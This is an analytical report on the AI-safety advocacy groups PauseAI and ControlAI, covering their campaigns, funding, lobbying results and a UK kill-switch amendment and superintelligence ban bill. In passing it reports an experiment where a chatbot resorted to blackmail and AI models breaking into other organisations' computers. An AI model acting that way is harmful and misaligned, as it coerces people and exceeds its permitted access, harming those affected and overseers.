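Most chapters are probably closer to Australia's, which publishes a log of its work. PauseAI records that the Australian group had 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026 and that 168 people signed its petition to the House of Representatives. At one festival stall, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute. The group still got results from politicians. Five signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence after volunteers sent emails and asked a question at a public meeting. An assistant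 minister, Andrew Leigh, also told a volunteer in public that AI development should have red lines. The log lists the government's new AI Safety Institute among the chapter's achieved policy goals, but gives no evidence that the chapter helped create it.

PauseAI has no chapter in Asia, though Longterm Wiki lists national groups in Europe, North America, Africa and Australia. This gap matters because a treaty that left out China would not stop the AI race. Da Rui and Fournes want to open chapters in Asia if they can raise about $1 million a year, and they argue that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. Besides money, the obstacles include the Chinese government's very low tolerance for independent protest and high public trust in AI, which 87 percent of people in China said they trusted in a November 2025 Edelman poll, compared with 32 percent in the United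 States. PauseAI may have more success in countries such as India, Japan and South Korea, which could press China and the United States to negotiate.

### Campaigns aimed at politicians

PauseAI's first coordinated campaign concerned an AI summit in India, although the organisation had no chapters in Asia. World leaders met there from 16 to 20 February 2026, and twelve chapters urged their governments to make safety a priority. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. The numbers varied a lot between countries, and the Australian group contributed just 70 emails and 70 signatures. Da Rui and Fournes call the campaign a successful test of their infrastructure. The Australian chapter complained afterwards that its government had ignored the risks at the summit.

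On 23 February PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament and, according to PauseAI, a demonstration outside. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, hosted the conference, and Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Eight members of the European Parliament attended, about one in ninety. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the European Union's AI law through parliament, suggested extending the law's code of practice. PauseAI's leaders describe his proposal differently. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as restrictions on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability, while Miller describes it as rules on how companies use their systems internally. Restrictions on development would be a step towards a pause and would go much further than rules on internal use.

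The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Its statement calling on the government to support red lines for AI was signed by 152 professors and mentioned in a newsletter from the newspaper *Die Zeit* and on several national radio programmes. The statement is PauseAI's clearest success with academics, though the professors endorsed red lines, not a pause.

In Britain, 63 politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter in August 2025, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the institute and ministers had their own reasons to ask for access. PauseAI UK also helped to arrange a parliamentary debate that December.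 Three MPs used its notes in their speeches, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that PauseAI UK had suggested. Other events were smaller. The group's screening of a documentary in Parliament drew two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff from Parliament.

### The London marches

On 28 February 2026, marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, which Demis Hassabis had already said he would do in principle. PauseAI's press release quoted Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50 percent. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which the typical AI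 researcher gives about 5 percent, even allowing for differences in the question.

PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also estimates that about 300 people were there at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. The reporter met children's book illustrators who were angry about companies copying their work, and people worried about the water data centres use. One man with a degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction.

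Miller writes that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A sympathetic critic pointed out that about half the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Excluding them, the critic put turnout at four protests over two and a half years at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, so attendance grew but did not double regularly. Miller replied that nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise, and that many marchers supported both groups.

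The next march, on 21 November, nearly nine months later, was a better test of the claim. PauseAI UK led about 1,000 people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. That was more than the 710 or so that doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced. But the march came after the September warnings, and one surge after a major news story doesn't show that the growth is steady.

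Miller imagines a march of a million people that obliges the prime minister to open negotiations. A crowd of 1,000 would have to double ten times to reach that size, which would take almost six years at the rate Miller gives. Miller therefore expects a serious but survivable AI disaster to bring most of the people out. The same critic tried to estimate the chance of this scenario. The critic put the chance that the trend continues at 50 percent, the chance of such a disaster at 10 percent, and the chance that the government responds at 10 percent:

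0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

Miller objected that these events aren't independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster than before one. Miller put the chance of the disaster at about 30 percent. The objection is sound, but all these figures are guesses, and a strategy that depends on a disaster can work only if the disaster leaves enough time to negotiate.

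### The September surge

PauseAI had been preparing for an event like Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Da Rui and Fournes had written about what the activists Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than usual suddenly want to take part and only an existing movement can make use of their help. After Coxon resigned, Fournes urged people to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, going to protests and speaking out.

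Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up in recent days. PauseAI supporters protested at the gates of Downing Street that week. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday. On the Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government had to "heed the warnings" of those developing AI and was ready to work with other countries. She didn't promise a pause, and she was responding to people inside the AI companies, who had caused widespread alarm that month.

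The sign-ups were progress for a group that had recently had only dozens of active volunteers, but signing up usually takes less than a minute. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of the new supporters joined the November march. Many must live too far from London to attend, and the thousand people at the march were still more than three times the February crowd. A better measure would be how many of the new supporters are still writing to politicians or attending local meetings a year later.

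### Running out of money

The whole PauseAI federation spent less than $600,000 over three years, or about $200,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. PauseAI's work would normally have cost more, but people such as Fournes worked without pay. Longterm Wiki reports that PauseAI had raised $715,000 by December 2025. The two figures could both be right, since a group may raise money before it spends it.

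Da Rui and Fournes warned in June 2026 that PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year just to keep its central team and two conferences going. About $1 million a year would let it hire more organisers and a fundraiser, so that it was "never again one grant away from closing", and $3.5 million would pay for its first advertising campaigns. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, and the central organisation could support it only until the end of June.

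PauseAI kept operating past October. Soon after the appeal, its leaders reported a large donation that they expected to cover another two months, and said they would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. PauseAI UK was still organising protests in November. But the donation would have funded PauseAI only until about December, and it is unclear how much money the September surge brought in. If 20,000 of the new supporters each gave $15 a year, they would cover the $300,000. But even the French chapter had only a little over a hundred paying members before the surge, so most people who sign up probably won't donate.

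### Do politicians need an organised public?

PauseAI bases its strategy on the claim that politicians who accept the case for a pause won't act until enough voters demand it. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from a professional lobbying group such as ControlAI, believes it, and does nothing. No constituents have written to her about AI, and acting would mean a fight with an industry her government wants to attract. They say something similar happened at their own conference, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, whose clients forgive losses when every other fund is losing money too but leave when only their own manager is.

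One conversation is weak evidence, and a politician who doesn't want to act may use the lack of public support as an excuse. PauseAI's own record also counts against the claim, because its best results with politicians came before it had many supporters. A few volunteers in Australia got five signatures for a ban on superintelligence, and a small team in Britain got 63 for its letter. Competent lobbying by a handful of people seems to be enough to get a signature or a speech.

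A reader of the appeal who works on AI policy in France offered another counterexample, that the American administration had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without organised public demand. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but argued more narrowly that companies would keep lobbying against a treaty because it would limit a powerful industry for years. He added that one president can cancel an order that another issued overnight. This version is more convincing, because signing a letter carries almost no risk for a politician, while voting against an industry that promises jobs and investment could end a career. PauseAI hasn't yet asked many politicians to take that kind of risk, so its theory remains largely untested.

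Politicians need to believe that people will change their vote over an issue, which is much harder to show than concern. The nuclear freeze campaign had wide support but didn't decide the 1984 election, which gives some reason to doubt that concern changes votes. PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, may not help much with this. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians notice constituents who take the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, so it produces more emails, but each one shows less commitment.

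### Capture by abler politicians

Some critics agree with PauseAI about the danger but worry that someone else will take over the movement. They assume that PauseAI's organisers are not especially skilled at politics, and argue that if the organisers create strong public demand for action on AI, more skilled people will try to use it for their own ends. AI companies might form a body to regulate themselves, persuade governments to give it a seat on the panel that approves research, and then block their rivals while continuing their own work as "safety research". The critics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to restrain the railways and which, on some accounts, the railways later used to suppress competition.

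PauseAI's leaders reply that a precise demand protects them, because supporters who joined for a pause will notice if they are offered less. They also rely on the charter, staying out of party politics, and volunteers with experience of other movements. When one Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had campaigned on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing. Others answered that this objection applies to any attempt to regulate AI, and that the risk of capture justifies doing nothing only if a captured law would be worse than no law.

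A movement can fail even if nobody takes it over. The 1963 nuclear test ban calmed the public while testing continued underground. A treaty that paused commercial AI but exempted military or safety research could have the same effect. Many of the people who had marched would think they had won, although experts would see the gap at once.

### Drift towards other grievances

A movement against dangerous AI can turn into a movement against AI in general. A director of PauseAI Australia guesses that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms. The Australian group accepts them but keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

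Other chapters have been less strict. PauseAI's second coordinated campaign had the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". In France it involved three simultaneous demonstrations, six partner organisations and an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers. Miller regards jobs and autonomous weapons as ways to lead people to the subject of extinction, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but volunteers still have to raise that subject. One person at the February march complained that a PauseAI speaker there never mentioned existential risk, though Transformer heard others from the group do so. Da Rui and Fournes write that at the discussion afterwards, people who had come about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The same marcher, who also attended the discussion, replied that nobody seemed to change their mind and that the organisers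 had agreed on the demand beforehand.

The autumn marches suggest that PauseAI may not need a wider list of complaints about AI to draw a crowd. About 1,000 people came to its November march, which it organised under its own name and centred on a treaty. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion held the March Against the Machines in London. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and the environment as reasons to attend, and doesn't mention extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the turnout in the hundreds. The comparison is rough, since the organisers had different mailing lists and some people may not march twice in a fortnight, but it gives PauseAI little reason to dilute its message.

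### The quarrel with PauseAI US

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is the best-known group that shares PauseAI's name, but PauseAI's brand licence doesn't cover it. It has its own staff and funding, and Miller describes it as fully independent. In mid-2026 it had three employees, who said their main priority was arranging for volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. The group attracts more attention for Elmore's social media posts, in which she tells people who work at AI companies, and those who associate with them, that they are doing something seriously wrong.

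The posts have angered many people who share Elmore's fears. Elmore's colleague Alvaro Cuba defended them to a possible donor by saying that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise. An AI safety advocate, whom Elmore had attacked for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, then told Cuba that such attacks were vile and made the group hard to work with. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* includes a summary of Elmore's argument that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that public confrontation brings in donations and recruits. A commenter there doubted this, because harsh moral condemnation doesn't seem to have worked well for animal rights campaigners.

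This could be a negative radical flank effect, though in this case both groups use the same name. One reader of the appeal told da Rui and Fournes that anything PauseAI US does reflects on PauseAI, whatever the legal arrangements. They had addressed the matter in only one sentence, saying that the two organisations were distinct. By the start of September 2026 PauseAI had formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, just before the Coxon story sent thousands of new people looking for a group to join. Most of those people will never hear about the split. The withdrawal leaves PauseAI without an endorsed group in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based and where any treaty would need the president's support.

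## ControlAI and its briefings of lawmakers

ControlAI, a London non-profit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and tries to persuade them by approaching individual lawmakers. Its staff began writing to British parliamentarians in late 2024, and by May 2026 they had 125 supporters in the country's legislatures. Some have held debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords, proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI, and introduced ControlAI's draft bill to ban superintelligence. The government has rejected the kill switch, and the bill has almost no chance of passing without the government's support.

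### From a cold email to a public statement

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The group writes policies that would prevent superintelligence, tries to inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks each to take a public position. With British politicians it follows five steps. Staff first ask for a meeting with a politician they have never met. At the meeting, they explain privately that superintelligence could kill everyone. They then ask the politician to sign a statement and appear on the group's website. Next, they encourage the new supporter to speak publicly, and finally to act in parliament, for example by securing a debate or proposing an amendment.

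Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and head, described the results of these briefings in a post signed Andrea (2026). Staff tell lawmakers about the danger of extinction "without mincing words", and often meet people who had never heard of it but leave as supporters. One of Bliss's interviewees thought that almost no policymakers took extinction seriously, but ControlAI's experience suggests that many had never been told about it. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, but that advice may matter less for a politician who has agreed to listen.

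The privacy probably helps too, because an MP can ask a basic question or raise a doubt without reading about it in the newspapers, as scientists could at Pugwash. The later steps are public, and each requires a little more of the MP than the one before. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), for example, a Labour politician praised the government's investment in AI and then argued that the leading companies want something different: machines that can outcompete people at most valuable work.

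### What supporters sign

In the British statement, the signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023. They praise specialised AI for helping science, growth and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

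ControlAI uses the famous names even more heavily with the public. It displays portraits of Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis appears as both a Nobel laureate and a company head. A politician who is afraid of sounding foolish can answer that even the people building the technology are worried. But the sentence that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei endorsed contains no policy. ControlAI puts their portraits below a line about prohibiting superintelligence, though none of the three has signed a call for a prohibition.

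In this statement, the politicians mention extinction only as something other people have warned about, and they ask for regulation, not a ban. The promise they want the government to keep comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing the party. This makes the statement easy to support and a good choice for a group starting with no contacts, but the 125 signatures don't show how many politicians support what ControlAI wants.

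The campaign's wording leaves much room for interpretation, as the views of Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead it, show. When Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, asked what success would look like, Berger wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. ControlAI can accept that investment if it goes to specialised systems, but a minister could just as easily spend the money on trying to catch up with the American companies.

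### The British results

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the fullest account of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, comparing it with other British campaigns. lgonza is a member of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group. They count 125 supporters by 5 May, sixteen months after the first cold approaches. Westminster accounted for 93, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the devolved legislatures for 32. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office.

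About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. If all 160 meetings counted towards it, briefings won about 78 signatures:

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

That leaves about 47 supporters, which suggests that more than a third signed without a briefing. The figure is rough because some meetings may have been with people who had already signed. The success rate also excludes politicians who ignored the first email, and those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

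The supporters are politically varied and include the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the right-wing Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Few causes attract both McDonnell and Swayne, and the mix makes it hard for either main party to dismiss the campaign as the other's project.

Recruitment has slowed, however. ControlAI had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026, an average of about eight a month since the campaign began. It added about 15 between then and early May, roughly four a month. Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July, as did ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* in August. The group may have moved staff time to legislation. It may also have already signed up most of the politicians who were easy to persuade.

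### Was it faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any of them. They recommend giving it more money. They also disclose that some ControlAI staff founded the Torchbearer Community and belong to it, that the two groups work together, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. Much of the data came from ControlAI itself. They published their figures, though, so anyone can redo the sums.

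They consider Zero Hour, a small group, the closest match. It has asked parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020 and has persuaded 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years.

ControlAI: 125 ÷ 1.33 years ≈ 94 a year

Zero Hour: 246 ÷ 5.5 years ≈ 45 a year

ControlAI was therefore about twice as fast. But it had about three people working on parliament, while Zero Hour had one or two. Assuming 1.5 for Zero Hour, the gap almost disappears:

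ControlAI: 94 ÷ 3 ≈ 31 supporters per staff-year

Zero Hour: 45 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 30 supporters per staff-year

Even this small lead depends on the assumed number of Zero Hour staff working on parliament. With one person, Zero Hour would have won 45 supporters per staff-year, and with two, about 22. Most of its roughly 15 workers were volunteers, and some of them must have helped with parliament.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of politician. All 246 of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster, but only three-quarters of ControlAI's did. The table has a separate row for ControlAI's Westminster supporters and includes two other campaigns that recruited MPs quickly. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, wanted a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

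| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters a year | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

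At Westminster alone, ControlAI was still faster than Zero Hour but probably less efficient. The second row slightly understates ControlAI's performance, because its staff spent some of their time on the devolved legislatures.

Counting only MPs changes the result more. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge signed up MPs more than twice as fast, and the Big Ask more than three times as fast. A campaign for legislation needs MPs above all, because peers can debate and amend bills but don't face voters and can usually only delay a law that the Commons wants.

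lgonza and the co-author also compare ControlAI with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which persuaded 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in about two months. They calculate that this was 6.8 percent of all councillors, and that ControlAI had reached 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. But 125 is 8.9 percent of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster. They seem to have counted the 32 devolved supporters but not the legislatures those supporters sit in. Including the 279 or so devolved seats brings ControlAI's share down to about 7.4 percent.

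Some of the other comparisons are of little use. After 40 years, Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has more than 375 parliamentarians in the groups it supports, but dividing 375 by 40 doesn't give its recruitment rate, because members retire and lose their seats. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, not lawmakers. The eight campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, and were chosen for variety instead of by a fixed rule, so it's unclear how ControlAI would have ranked against a different eight. ControlAI's first sixteen months are also compared with several much longer periods. Most campaigns recruit their easiest supporters first, and ControlAI's recruitment had already slowed by the end of the sixteen months.

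lgonza and their co-author rate what ControlAI and Zero Hour each asked of politicians as a high level of commitment. Zero Hour asked them to support a particular bill, whose costs opponents could attack, whereas the politicians who backed ControlAI asked the government to keep a promise it had already made.

ControlAI deserves some credit for the novelty of its subject, because an MP who has never heard of a danger is harder to win over than one who has campaigned on it for years. When Zero Hour started, Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act, set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. Before the People's Pledge began, 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the launch. ControlAI began with no contacts, and only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction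 from AI.

But the issue's novelty also helped ControlAI. Most MPs had no settled view on superintelligence, their parties had no official line against the statement, and no group of voters was likely to punish them for signing. They had also seen Sunak's 2023 AI summit and the arrival of ChatGPT. ControlAI may find it much harder to recruit the next 125 supporters if companies start threatening to take investment elsewhere.

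lgonza and the co-author call more funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but they compare staff numbers, not costs, and give no budget for any of the nine campaigns. Miotti says only that ControlAI had fewer than 15 people and a budget that was small compared with the scale of the problem. A donor would also need to know what a signature is worth, which depends on what supporters do after signing.

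### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI wants informed governments to ban superintelligence at home and then form a coalition to stop it everywhere. The coalition would rely on inspections, sanctions and other tools that countries already use against the spread of nuclear weapons. ControlAI tried its approach in Britain first, and Miotti wants the organisation to work in every G7 country.

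By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, up from 279 in March. In Canada a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, a faster rate per person than the British team's. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign, and ControlAI has begun asking Canadian politicians to back a prohibition outright. The Canadian Parliament has held hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea Miotti attributes to the group's work. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence statement in 2023. These witnesses put the case for extinction risk on the parliamentary record, but they already agreed with ControlAI about the danger.

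ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. It reports briefings there and in the United States but gives no count of supporters, so it is hard to tell whether its success rate in either country matches the British one. By May 2026 the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3 percent of the total, and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. A meeting with an aide is much easier to get than one with a senator.

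On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in several countries on such bans. But the Future of Life Institute and others had also been pressing for one, and Sanders had already demanded a pause on advanced AI, so he may not have needed a briefing to propose the bill.

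### Paid videos and ready-made emails

ControlAI has reached far more of the public through videos by other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video that the group paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. By January 2026 it had worked on 14 such videos, including one titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them.

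Paying creators gives a campaign an audience that already trusts the presenter, but the presenter may not believe the message. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", but added that the technology was very weird. Green also interviews people with opposing views on a personal channel, without sponsorship. Viewers may trust the warning less if they learn that it was an advertisement, and even less if they learn that the presenter doubts it.

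Other groups also pay for this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The money rewards popular videos, which are not always the most careful ones. According to Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail drew few viewers until Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

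Opponents have criticised the spending. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and civil rights in AI, makes the more serious argument that money has divided the field into camps. As a result, Hickok argues, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

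ControlAI also has a tool on its website that helps the public write to lawmakers. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used it to send over 160,000 messages. The group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain.

In Britain the emails have won few supporters among lawmakers. Subscribers there sent more than 10,000, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these directly produced between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. ControlAI says on its home page that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". That is true of a few lawmakers at most, unless the emails also made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which nobody has measured.

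ControlAI seems to accept PauseAI's view that briefings need support from voters, since it has started local Citizens Chapters where worried people can meet and organise.

### Who gets to see ministers

Ministers decide which bills the government supports, and AI companies meet them far more often than ControlAI does. lgonza and a co-author went through official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, or about five a week. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting, and none at that department.

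The science department had 8.7 times as many meetings with industry as with everyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had three firms each.

These figures don't prove that the companies got what they wanted. A science department is supposed to talk to technology companies, and many of the meetings may have been about data centres or software for hospitals. ControlAI also had less reason than the companies to seek out ministers, because it planned to start with backbenchers and peers. The official record leaves out meetings with special advisers and ordinary MPs, so either side may have lobbied more than the record shows. Still, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, it prepared a full draft bill with parliamentary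 lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

Still, a minister who hears from AI companies every day will know their objections to a new law in detail, but may know ControlAI's case only from a backbencher's speech.

### The kill switch

After ControlAI's briefings, its supporters began by holding two debates in the House of Lords. In one, on 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Debates like this end without a vote, so a minister has to reply but does not have to act.

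In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru sponsored it. It would have allowed the government to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. A minister could have used the powers only after concluding that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

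The full text, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), contains several safeguards. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, and an operator whose premises or systems the government had closed by force could have gone to the High Court. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. The government would also have reported every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

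ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It appeared only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly report, so a company could have gone on building such a system without breaking the proposed law.

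MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, argued that Britain should be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan recognised these concerns but declined the amendment. He said the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security, including orders to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

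That answer covered the legal power but not the equipment or the exercises. An order to shut down a data centre may fail if nobody has tested how to do it. Even so, the sponsors never forced a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that MPs did vote on that day, all of which the government defeated by majorities of between 84 and 178.

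In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed similar emergency powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him as calling them a "vital safety net". The government rejected this proposal too. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere.

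This is a good objection to relying on a British kill switch against a superintelligence built in California, but a poor one if a rogue system is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals. ControlAI uses the same argument to call for an international ban.

The government did later act on AI in the same bill. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it learn from AI-related cyber security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause from about the same time that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause is closer to the binding regulation in ControlAI's statement than anything ministers had offered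 in June.

ControlAI's supporters had kept raising the subject with ministers for seven months, which may have helped. But during the summer AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, and a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, so the government could easily have reached the same conclusion without any briefings. By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs voted on a change to one of the Lords' amendments, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

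### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked it with Sanders's bill and with growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

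This bill, unlike the statement and the kill switch, contains what ControlAI really wants. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, and offenders would face large fines or prison. The government would monitor and restrict steps towards such systems, and would have to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

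A regulator would find this definition hard to apply, because nobody can test a system's capabilities until it exists. The rules on earlier steps would therefore have most of the practical effect. They would also cause most of the disagreement, because the same chips and training methods produce the specialised AI that ControlAI's supporters praise.

Sobel argued for the bill in PoliticsHome, where he cited Nobel laureates, leading scientists and company heads in nearly the same words as ControlAI's statement. He said that no country could control superintelligence as a weapon, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If governments came to believe this, they would have a selfish reason to stop racing to build it.

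Private members' bills like Sobel's, which an individual MP introduces without government backing, very rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use them to raise awareness. A published bill still has some value, because it gives officials and opponents a text to examine and could be ready if a crisis made ministers want one. It also lets ControlAI test its supporters better, by asking whether they would vote for a ban.

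British politicians have broken firmer promises than the one in ControlAI's statement. All 57 Liberal Democrats elected to the Commons in 2010 had signed a students' pledge to vote against higher university fees. Their party then joined a coalition government, and that December only 21 of them voted against the increase, even though large numbers of students were watching.

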